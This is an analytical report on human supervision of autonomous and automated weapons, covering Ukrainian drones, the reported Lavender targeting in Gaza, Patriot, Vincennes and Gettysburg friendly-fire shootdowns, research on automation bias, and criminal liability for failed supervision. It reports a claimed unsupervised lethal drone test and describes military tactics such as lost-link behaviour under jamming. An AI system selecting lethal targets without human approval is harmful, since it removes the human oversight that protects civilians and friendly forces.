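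Autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A commander who forbids it will lose many more drones, and some of the targets those drones miss will go on killing Ukrainian soldiers.

These drones are semi-autonomous under the US definition, but their operators can no longer abort an attack once the link fails. That period can last longer when a drone can recognize its target from farther away. The same CSIS study reports that this distance has grown from 300 meters to an average of one kilometer in combat, and up to two in the best conditions. If a drone locks on at the greatest possible distance and flies at an assumed 100 kilometers per hour, the time it takes to reach the target has grown from 11 seconds to 36, and can reach 72.

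Ukraine may have tested full autonomy once. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) cites a June 2026 statement by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company. He said that around mid-2024, ten drones cut their links near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for targets and attacked without human input. Piloted drones sent to inspect the area found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). The claim that the autonomous drones killed them is inferred from those bodies.

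The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. It bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, though officials have talked with defense companies about loosening the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). InternetUA quotes a Ukrainian commander who said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems.

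### Whether speed makes supervision impossible

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who taught law at the US Naval War College, made an early and influential case in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that people would have to leave the loop. They expected the United States to stop requiring human approval of lethal attacks because approval takes many staff, an enemy can jam the link, and future combat may be too fast for operators to keep up. They argued that a force that kept people in the loop would observe, decide and act more slowly than its enemy and lose the initiative. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely.

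This shows that supervision is impossible only if most fighting is too fast for people, a force must match its rival's speed, and decisions made in advance cannot replace those made during the attack.

Few missions are as fast as the last stage of missile defense, and even some air defense leaves time for human approval. Ukraine has tested a drone that intercepts Russian Shahed attack drones, including in a region where Shaheds arrive in large numbers. An operator selects the target with one click, and software does 95 percent of the work from launch to interception, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*. The newest jet-powered attack drones reach 600 kilometers per hour, and at that speed they take two minutes to cover 20 kilometers. In an offensive strike, the attacker usually chooses when to begin. If a munition searches a road for an hour unsupervised, the reason is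 jamming or its design, not a lack of time.

A defender must react quickly to stop an incoming missile before it lands, but a rival's speed does not force anyone to choose offensive targets faster. A military that approves strikes more slowly than its rival may still be at a disadvantage, but the size of that disadvantage depends on how many of the rival's extra strikes hit something worth hitting. Nobody has published evidence that the drones in Ukraine's reported test chose targets better than pilots would have.

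Earlier decisions can replace later ones only where little will change in between. That is true for a captain who sets a gun to shoot down incoming missiles, but not for a commander who sends a drone after trucks on a road that civilians also use.

### When unsupervised use can be lawful

Schmitt and Thurnher use this reliance on circumstances to defend weapons that nobody supervises. They distinguish a weapon that is always unlawful from a lawful weapon that someone uses unlawfully. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to hit a particular military target in a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful. But Iraq could lawfully have fired the same missiles at troops in open desert.

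They argue that, by the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian can be lawful where there are no civilians. They give the examples of a tank formation in a remote desert and warships far from shipping routes. The same weapon would be unlawful on a road that carries both military and civilian traffic. They also argue that autonomous weapons cannot be held to a higher legal standard than weapons that people operate. A weapon is not unlawful just because enemies can deceive its software by disguising themselves as civilians, since the same trick has always worked on human soldiers.

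This is a good argument against the claim that every unsupervised attack breaks the law. But it applies narrowly, because someone has to know that the area is empty and will stay empty until the weapon stops. A shepherd could cross a desert target area or a tank crew could surrender, and without a link nobody could send the weapon that information. The argument works best for short attacks on military equipment in places that a force has just checked, and it gives little support to a V2U searching near villages.

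### Escalation before anyone can react

Speed creates another danger when both sides automate. In his Small Wars Journal article, Gerald Mako warns of a battlefield "flash crash", a term from finance. In May 2010, automated trading helped drive US share prices sharply down and back up within about half an hour.

A military version might begin with a patrol drone that mistakes another country's drone for an attacker and fires. The other side's system detects the shot and fires at the ship that launched the patrol drone. The ship's defenses respond, and both sides have casualties before a senior officer knows anything has happened. Each system may have worked as its designers intended. The two sides can't easily test how their systems will interact in advance, because neither has access to the other's software.

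No public record shows that such an exchange has happened, so it is hard to judge how likely one is. The likelihood depends partly on what the weapons can attack. A gun that fires only at objects about to hit its own ship can do little to widen a conflict. The danger is much greater with systems that strike back at the source of an attack. Commanders can therefore let software intercept incoming weapons but require a person to approve any attack on the ship, aircraft or launcher that sent them. The defender loses little time this way, because the incoming weapon is the urgent threat.

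### Twenty-second approvals in Gaza

People sometimes decide in seconds even when the fighting is not fast. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, with the Hebrew site Local Call, that the Israeli army had used software called Lavender to mark Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, one of whom said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. According to the report, officers often checked only that the target was a man, although they knew that the software was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

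The army denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently. Several officers gave detailed accounts, but outsiders have not been able to check them against the army's records.

Even if the report is accurate, it does not describe an autonomous weapon, because the software only recommended people as targets. Officers approved the targets, and others carried out the bombing.

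No incoming missile forced officers to check each target in 20 seconds. At that pace, an officer finishes 50 targets in about 17 minutes. Spending five minutes on each would take a little over four hours, which fits in a working day. On the officers' account, then, the army could have had more careful checks by accepting fewer targets or assigning more staff. Haste makes people more likely to miss errors here, as it does in a missile attack, but the remedy is different because the army controls the pace.

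### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Where it works best | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow authorization in advance | Military equipment in places that change little | Nobody can respond if civilians arrive |
| Automatic mode only under attack | Ships and bases | The crew may switch it on too late |
| Earlier warning | Slower missiles, and those that fly below the ship's radar horizon | Extra sensors are expensive, and they gain less time against fast missiles |
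| Return or self-deactivation when the link fails | Drones that search for targets | The enemy can stop an attack by jamming |
| A slower pace | Attacks whose timing the force controls | Some targets escape |

Earlier warning is the best remedy where a force can get it, because it gives people more time without restricting the weapon. An aircraft or another ship can see a low-flying missile before the target ship does. But detecting the missile 10 kilometers farther away adds 33 seconds of warning if it flies at 300 meters per second, and only 11 seconds if it flies at 900.

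When warning is still too short, a ship needs an automatic mode. US policy exempts supervised defenses against time-critical attacks from senior review. The captain should decide beforehand what justifies switching the mode on, such as a detected launch or entry into waters within range of enemy missiles, and what requires switching it off, such as a returning helicopter. A crew that waits until it sees the missile may have only the few seconds the Gravely had, but leaving the mode on all day makes the gun a danger to friendly aircraft even when nobody is attacking.

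Drones need a separate order for a lost link, especially since the US directive no longer contains a default. What the drone should do depends on how far the attack has gone:

- **Before anyone has selected a target,** the drone should stop searching and return, or wait in a safe area for the link to come back.
- **After an operator has selected a target,** it may finish the attack if the remaining flight is short and civilians are unlikely to arrive in that time. The order should state the maximum number of seconds.
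- **If it can neither reconnect nor return,** it should disarm itself or come down in a place the unit has chosen in advance, because an armed drone that crashes in a town is also a danger.

An enemy can exploit the first rule by jamming a wide area, which sends every searching drone home. This serious weakness explains why makers remove the link altogether. Autonomous navigation partly solves the problem by letting a drone cross a jammed area and request approval on the other side. The drone can also still strike a fixed target that people checked before launch.

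If the whole target area is jammed, the commander has to choose between a weapon that nobody can stop and a slower or more dangerous method, such as waiting for the enemy to move or sending a crewed aircraft. An unsupervised attack with a short time limit may be justified over empty sea. In a town, the commander should accept the delay, even though some targets will get away and may attack again.

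## Keeping supervisors able to catch errors

A commander who uses only supervised weapons relies on the supervisor to catch errors. A supervisor with a good display, enough time and a working stop control can still miss the one attack in hundreds that should not go ahead. Psychologists have studied this kind of failure since the 1940s, and air defense systems have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft with crews at the controls.

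### Why people watch reliable machines badly

Attention falls during a long watch. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had Royal Air Force cadets watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report each double jump. They missed about 15 percent of these double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to find objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. Someone supervising a reliable weapon may see a wrong target much less often than once in a hundred targets.

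Operators lose skills because the machine does the work that used to keep them in practice. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) acknowledged that officers running the Patriot air defense system had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

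Operators trust an automated system more with each correct result, and eventually they stop checking it. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers monitor an automated system while doing two other tasks by hand. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, and about 80 percent when its reliability varied. Volunteers who only monitored the system caught nearly all of its failures, which is a good reason not to give a weapon's supervisor other work.

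Trusting an automated aid can even make people miss more problems than they would without one. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared students who watched simulated cockpit gauges with and without an automated aid. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. Both groups could see the same gauges, so this is a clear case of automation bias.

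### The British Tornado

On the night of March 22, 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. Like the Phalanx gun, it has an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes what the crew that fired on the Tornado saw. They were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the aircraft began its descent. The computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at them. The crew checked it with IFF (identification friend or foe), which sends a coded query and waits for a coded reply. They received no reply and fired.

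The Tornado did not answer because its IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighboring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace.

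According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. A minute might have been long enough to call the next battery, but 10 seconds would not have been.

The British board of inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. The computer also used a very broad definition of an anti-radiation missile, covering missiles from around the world and not just those Iraq was known to have. US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*,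 2004), so better discipline would not have prevented the mistake.

### The US F/A-18

Eleven days later, on April 2, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. There are two accounts of how it happened.

*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) gives Central Command's account of the shootdown. Operators at one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command center, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, operators at a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for them. The reports reinforced one another, and the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. The operators treated the second report as confirmation, but two batteries of the same type can easily make the same mistake for the same reason.

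John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that after the Tornado was lost, units put their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look. Radar interference then produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker, searching for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found the F/A-18 instead.

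The accounts may describe the same order, since Hawley says making the launchers ready amounted to an order to fire. They differ on whether the officer intended to fire and whether the first radar track was the jet.

An Army board thought the officer had enough information to end the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight, and doubts that the crew knew what they had hit. The better chance to catch the error came a few seconds earlier. If the officer's display had clearly shown that the batteries were in automatic mode, or if firing had required a separate command, the order to get ready would have done no harm.

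### What Hawley found in Patriot crews

Patriots with US crews made 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley calls that 18 percent rate unacceptable. Yet the system may rarely have misjudged an aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the campaign, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The two wrongful shootdowns amount to about one in 20,000 flights. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by that much, even a tiny error rate makes a large share of the attacks wrongful.

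The board found that the Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft, and the board recommended giving operators more control.

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defense center asked Hawley's laboratory for help with what he called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed specialists and watched crews train. The team found that the Army had put inexperienced people in key positions and trained them in what its own board called "rote drills", while the job had changed from operating a weapon to supervising one.

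The team then observed a 2006 field test of new Patriot software meant to fix many of these problems. Crews completed the training events without reaching the required standard, and in the test they still shot down friendly aircraft in conditions like those of 2003. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still happened in tests, especially when events did not go as planned. By then the Army accepted that the system could be wrong and taught trainees to question its classifications. But it had not lengthened training much, and operators still changed jobs before they became really proficient.

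In 1992 Hawley warned the Army against relying on automatic mode, so he is partly defending his own prediction. But the two official inquiries and the Defense Science Board support him on the main points. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

The Vincennes was a US cruiser with Aegis, a computer system that tracks aircraft and missiles and directs a ship's weapons. On July 3, 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, it shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's inquiry.

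The Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and climbed toward Dubai. Its transponder sent a civilian code, but a sailor on the Vincennes reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The inquiry thought he had probably picked up a military aircraft at the airport, because his equipment was still querying that spot after the airliner had moved on. The crew also checked a list of civilian flights but found no match because the airliner had left late.

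The ship broadcast warnings on civilian and military distress frequencies and got no answer. As the aircraft came closer, crew members called out that it was descending and speeding up, as an attacker might, but the ship's recordings show that it was climbing the whole time. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight.

The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. In that time, someone could have read out the altitude twice, several seconds apart, which would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. But the large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude, so he depended on what others called out.

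The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed. It blamed stress and the crew's unconscious distortion of data to fit the attack they expected. Automation bias does not explain this case, because the crew would have done better to trust the machine. Training people to look for evidence against their first idea might have helped the passengers, but training them to be more suspicious of computers would not have.

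### The USS Gettysburg

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) contrasts the Army's trust in the Patriot with the Navy's more cautious use of automation in Aegis. A month after its publication, an Aegis cruiser shot down a US jet.

On December 21, 2024, aircraft from the carrier Harry S. Truman attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than expected. The cruiser Gettysburg directed the carrier group's air defense. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that Link 16, the network ships and jets use to share their positions, went down for about three hours that evening. Some later messages from returning aircraft went unacknowledged, and the Gettysburg's crew came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed.

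According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, two F/A-18 Super Hornets were still in the air, and the Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land. The radar plane overhead also had problems. The ship's crew first labeled the jets unknown, then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system should have corrected this, but it was not working, and the sailors on duty did not know that.

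The captain decided to fire, and the ship launched two missiles within about a minute. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile struck. The second jet's crew turned on their afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The Gettysburg had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

After someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the officer running the watch for the strike group gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser as one cause, meaning that people who might have corrected the captain did not press hard enough.

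Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave examples in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. A sailor on the Gettysburg identified the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly but did not persist. These details are less certain than the rest because Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the Navy released its findings, but they fit the official conclusion.

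A person decided to fire in this case, so requiring human approval would not have changed the outcome. An IFF warning light on the right screen might have changed it, as might an agreed stop call that anyone on the ship could give. The Gettysburg had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, so its crew had little practice telling the group's aircraft from threats.

### Incidents in 2026

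Friendly fire has continued in the war with Iran, but no published inquiry yet shows how much automation contributed. On March 2, 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15Es, and all six aviators survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the matter suspected a Kuwaiti fighter. President Trump later said that Patriot missiles had hit the jets, according to MEAWW's *Trump reveals US Patriot missiles downed 3 American F-15 jets over Kuwait*. If he was right, Patriot crews may have repeated the errors of 2003, but if a fighter pilot fired, it was probably a more ordinary case of mistaken identity.

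On December 4, the United States lost an F-16 after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (Phillips, 2026, *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*). The pilot ejected. Two days later, the military had not explained the error.

### Experiments on who trusts the machine

Inquiries study only the engagements that went wrong. Experiments can also count how often people accept good and bad advice.

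In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn describe an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friend or foe, and some could then revise their answer after getting a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much, but this leveled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators trust AI more without improving their judgment, so a unit should test operators after training to check that it has helped.

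The participants were members of the public who answered a survey and were not under fire. Soldiers have more training, but also more pressure and less time. In *AI and the future of warfare*, Lushenko (2023) surveyed officers at US war colleges and found that their trust in AI depended on how a force would use and oversee it. This is somewhat reassuring, but officers' stated trust does not show how they would act at a console. Hawley's work is still the best evidence on military users in action, and it covers crews who shot down friendly aircraft even though they knew they were being tested.

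In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), people judged from briefly shown images whether a target was an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, most people reversed their judgment, and their accuracy fell well below what they had managed alone. Deferring to the robot did harm because its advice was random, and would usually have helped if the advice had been good.

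### A thousand engagements

Supervision can be discouraging even for someone who does it well. As an invented example, suppose a weapon proposes 1,000 engagements, of which 5 are wrong. A supervisor who catches 60 percent of the wrong ones and mistakenly stops 5 percent of the sound ones would stop 3 wrong engagements and about 50 sound ones.

- Wrong engagements stopped: 60% of 5 = 3
- Sound engagements stopped: 5% of 995 = about 50
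- Share of stops that are mistaken: 50 ÷ 53 = about 94%

The supervisor is fairly accurate in each case, but there are 199 sound engagements for every wrong one, so even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than caught errors.

If the weapon proposes 20 engagements a day, the supervisor mistakenly stops it about once a day and catches a real error about once every 17 days. Colleagues are likely to complain about the mistaken stops, while a missed error may never be discovered if nobody investigates the strike. The supervisor learns that stopping the weapon is usually a mistake and starts doing it less often.

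| Supervisor | Wrong engagements stopped | Sound engagements stopped | Errors that pass | Decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60%, wrongly stops 5% | 3 | 50 | 2 | 94.8% |
| After criticism: catches 40%, wrongly stops 1% | 2 | 10 | 3 | 98.7% |
| Never intervenes | 0 | 0 | 5 | 99.5% |

A unit that grades supervisors by their share of correct decisions would give the highest grade to one who never intervenes. It should count missed errors and mistaken stops separately and decide how much each matters. The first supervisor stops about 17 sound engagements for each wrong one prevented. That ratio is good if a delayed strike can go ahead an hour later and the alternative is bombing a bus, but terrible for a ship under missile attack.

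The supervisor catches only 60 percent of the five errors, so two still pass. These two probably look the most like sound engagements, so anyone who checks the same screen again may well miss them too. A second person with different information, such as a list of the day's civilian flights, has a better chance of catching them.

### Training on failures

People check a machine's advice more thoroughly after they have seen it fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 volunteers learned to manage a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who saw wrong diagnoses during training later checked the computer's advice more thoroughly than the others. The training reduced insufficient checking but did not eliminate it. The experiment was small, and its operators had more time than a Patriot crew.

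Hawley similarly recommends that weapons crews practice on hard cases they have not seen before, learn which situations the software handles badly, and stay in the job long enough to become experts. The Defense Science Board asked for confusing scenarios with surprises that crews had not been told about. For the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, a useful exercise would have shown a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF descending toward the battery, and rewarded them for waiting.

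In a simulator, instructors can teach only the failures they have imagined. Real near-misses can supply more exercises, and a retired naval officer told TWZ in *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* that they happen "all the time".

After the Gettysburg incident, the Navy started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. It has not published evidence of how much better crews now perform.

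### Displays that show doubt and faults

A display that presents a guess as a fact gives the operator no reason to check it. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly a simulator with a computer that advised them about ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw a continuously updated estimate of the computer's confidence stalled the aircraft less often than those who did not, and were more willing to abandon its advice when it was wrong.

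A weapon's display should also show when a sensor or network has failed, because a fault changes what the other information means. If enemy missiles never answer an IFF query and friendly aircraft answer 99 times in 100, silence is 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friend. If IFF is working badly and friends answer 80 times in 100, silence is only five times as likely from a missile. The sailors on the Gettysburg did not know that IFF was down, so they greatly overestimated how strongly silence indicated a missile.

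Even the stronger figure is less convincing than it seems. In Iraq in 2003, there were 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, a silent object would still be 40 times more likely to be friendly than hostile if the crew knew nothing else about it. Its speed, height and direction can outweigh those odds, but a supervisor who knows how many friendly aircraft are nearby has a reason to check those readings closely.

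Extra information can also do harm if it makes the screen harder to read. The captain of the Vincennes needed one number, the aircraft's altitude, displayed where he could see it change.

### Planted errors and shorter watches

Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to keep screeners alert and to measure how many they catch. A unit could similarly mix false targets into the engagements a supervisor reviews, so that stopping the weapon no longer seems almost always wrong. In the example, planting 45 errors would raise the total from 5 to 50. The supervisor would catch about 30 errors and still make 50 mistaken stops, so the share of stops that are mistaken would fall from 94 to about 62 percent.

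The unit would also learn how well its supervisors catch errors. It cannot tell from five real errors whether a supervisor catches 60 percent or 90 percent, but fifty planted errors would let it estimate the rate to within about 14 percentage points.

Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterward. This suggests that a unit could give supervisors ten minutes of intensive practice before a watch instead of planting errors during it. Practicing beforehand would be safer with a live weapon, because a planted error might lead to a real shot, or a supervisor might dismiss a real error as another test. If a unit plants errors during operations, the weapon must be physically unable to fire in response.

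Good evidence supports shorter watches. When Mackworth's cadets alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance did not decline. Two people could cover one console this way, though they would have to hand over every 30 minutes. But shorter watches help only when the problem is fading attention. The crew that shot down the Tornado were looking straight at its symbol when they fired, and rest would not have helped them recognize it as an aircraft.

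### Holding fire by default

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, which supports designing weapons to hold fire until someone approves. Keeping launchers on standby was a safeguard of this kind, but it failed before the F/A-18 was lost because one ambiguous order took every launcher off standby at once. A safer design would use separate commands for "get ready" and "fire" and show each battery's mode to the person giving them.

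A hold-fire default also makes it harder to stop fast attacks. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force allowed Patriots to fire only with its specific permission. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for this, so the rule effectively took the Patriot out of use. He calls it lucky that there were no more missiles to shoot at. A unit could fire automatically at objects that fall like ballistic missiles and require approval for anything that could be an aircraft. False detections would still put aircraft at risk under that arrangement. The F/A-18 was shot down after the system reported a ballistic missile that was not there.

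A 20-second approval, like those reported in Gaza, is a weak barrier whatever the default.

### Whether people do better without automation

People without automation also shoot at the wrong targets. Friendly fire, mostly from crews who aimed their own weapons, caused about a quarter of US combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War. The Vincennes crew misread correct data. In 2003, Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, which crews could not have done by hand. Hawley himself supports highly automated defenses against large missile attacks, where operators who distrust the system and interfere too much would also be dangerous.

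This is a strong objection to removing automation, but it does not show that supervision is useless. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. Few of these experiments resemble combat, but they undermine the common assumption that adding a person always makes a system safer.

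A force can find out whether supervision improves results by running the same scenarios with the crew alone, the weapon alone, and the weapon under supervision. The scenarios should include broken identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, jammed links and civilian aircraft, and the force should count wrongful attacks and missed threats separately. If supervision makes the results worse in some situation, such as the last seconds of a missile attack, the crew should leave individual shots to the weapon and concentrate on when to switch it on and off. Where the supervisor catches errors that the software misses, the force should maintain that advantage with practice, rest and better information, and test it again whenever the software changes.

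## Judging whether an operator or commander is criminally liable

When supervision fails and an autonomous weapon kills civilians, investigators have to decide whether anyone committed a crime. Some lawyers argue that the answer depends heavily on how the force arranged the supervision. Criminal liability depends on what each person knew, could have prevented and had a duty to do, and the arrangement largely determines all three.

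Marta Bo, a legal researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues in *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023) that at least some uses of these weapons can lead to criminal responsibility only if a person was able to supervise, intervene and stop the attack. Otherwise, nobody would answer for unlawful attacks in those cases, so Bo wants a new treaty duty to keep human control. An earlier Opinio Juris post, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), gives part of the reason why responsibility depends on control. Courts normally convict people of crimes whose results they could foresee and whose course they could influence, and autonomy weakens both abilities.

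Judging whether an operator or commander is criminally liable still means predicting what courts will do. In 2025, Bo wrote in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had yet faced prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or other AI targeting system.

The rules also depend on the court. The International Criminal Court (ICC) applies the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created it. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to punish, in their own courts, the especially serious violations it lists as grave breaches. The United States is not a party to either treaty, so an American operator would most likely face a court-martial under US military law.

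### Acts, and failures to act

To convict someone of committing a war crime directly, a prosecutor must prove forbidden conduct and a guilty state of mind. The most likely charges are attacking civilians and launching an attack that causes excessive civilian harm.

*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a SIPRI study (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin 2022), shows that Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute define these crimes differently. The protocol requires that the attack kill or injure civilians, while under the Rome Statute directing an attack at civilians is enough, even if it misses. A prosecutor who relies on the protocol must therefore prove that the attack caused the deaths or injuries, which can be hard when nobody can reconstruct why the software chose its target. The Rome Statute's test for excessive harm is harder to meet than the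 protocol's, because the harm must be "clearly" excessive compared with the "overall" military advantage.

Neither treaty clearly makes it a separate crime to fail to aim at a specific military target, although careless use of an autonomous weapon may well take that form. Failing to take precautions, such as verifying a target, breaches international humanitarian law but is not in itself a war crime. A court could still treat that failure as evidence that a commander meant to hit civilians.

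Supervisors raise a further difficulty because the treaties describe unlawful attacks as things a person does, while a supervisor's typical fault is failing to act, as Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out. Bo cites Paola Gaeta, a scholar of international criminal law, for the related point that a forbidden attack caused by a system failure may not count as the act of the person who launched the weapon.

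Lawyers disagree about whether a person can commit a war crime by failing to stop an attack. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act "when under a duty to do so", and some national laws make such failures criminal. The governments that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions, so the statute does not contain one.

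Where courts accept liability for omissions, the person must have had a legal duty to act and the capacity to do so. The arrangement of supervision matters most here. Article 57 of the protocol imposes a duty to cancel or suspend unlawful attacks, and an order naming an operator as the supervisor makes it hard for that operator to say the duty belonged to someone else. A stop control that works in time gives the operator the capacity to act. An operator who watches a drone dive at a school but cannot stop it is not guilty of failing to stop it, though whoever launched it may be guilty of a different crime.

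### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person is normally criminally liable only if they acted with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a civilian's death, they must have wanted it or been aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) notes that ICC judges have read those words as requiring virtual certainty. Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully" instead.

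| State of mind of the person using the weapon | Grave breach under Additional Protocol I | War crime under the Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Programs the weapon to attack civilians | Yes | Yes |
| Is virtually certain that it will attack civilians | Yes | Yes |
| Sees a serious risk that it will, and takes it without justification (recklessness) | Probably, but disputed | Probably not, but disputed |
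| Fails to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed (negligence) | No | No |
| Could not have foreseen what the weapon did | No | No |

Recklessness is the disputed case and also the most likely one, because few commanders want to kill civilians but many may send a weapon into a place where they know it could do so. In the Red Cross's commentary on the protocol, "wilfully" covers someone who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia agreed.

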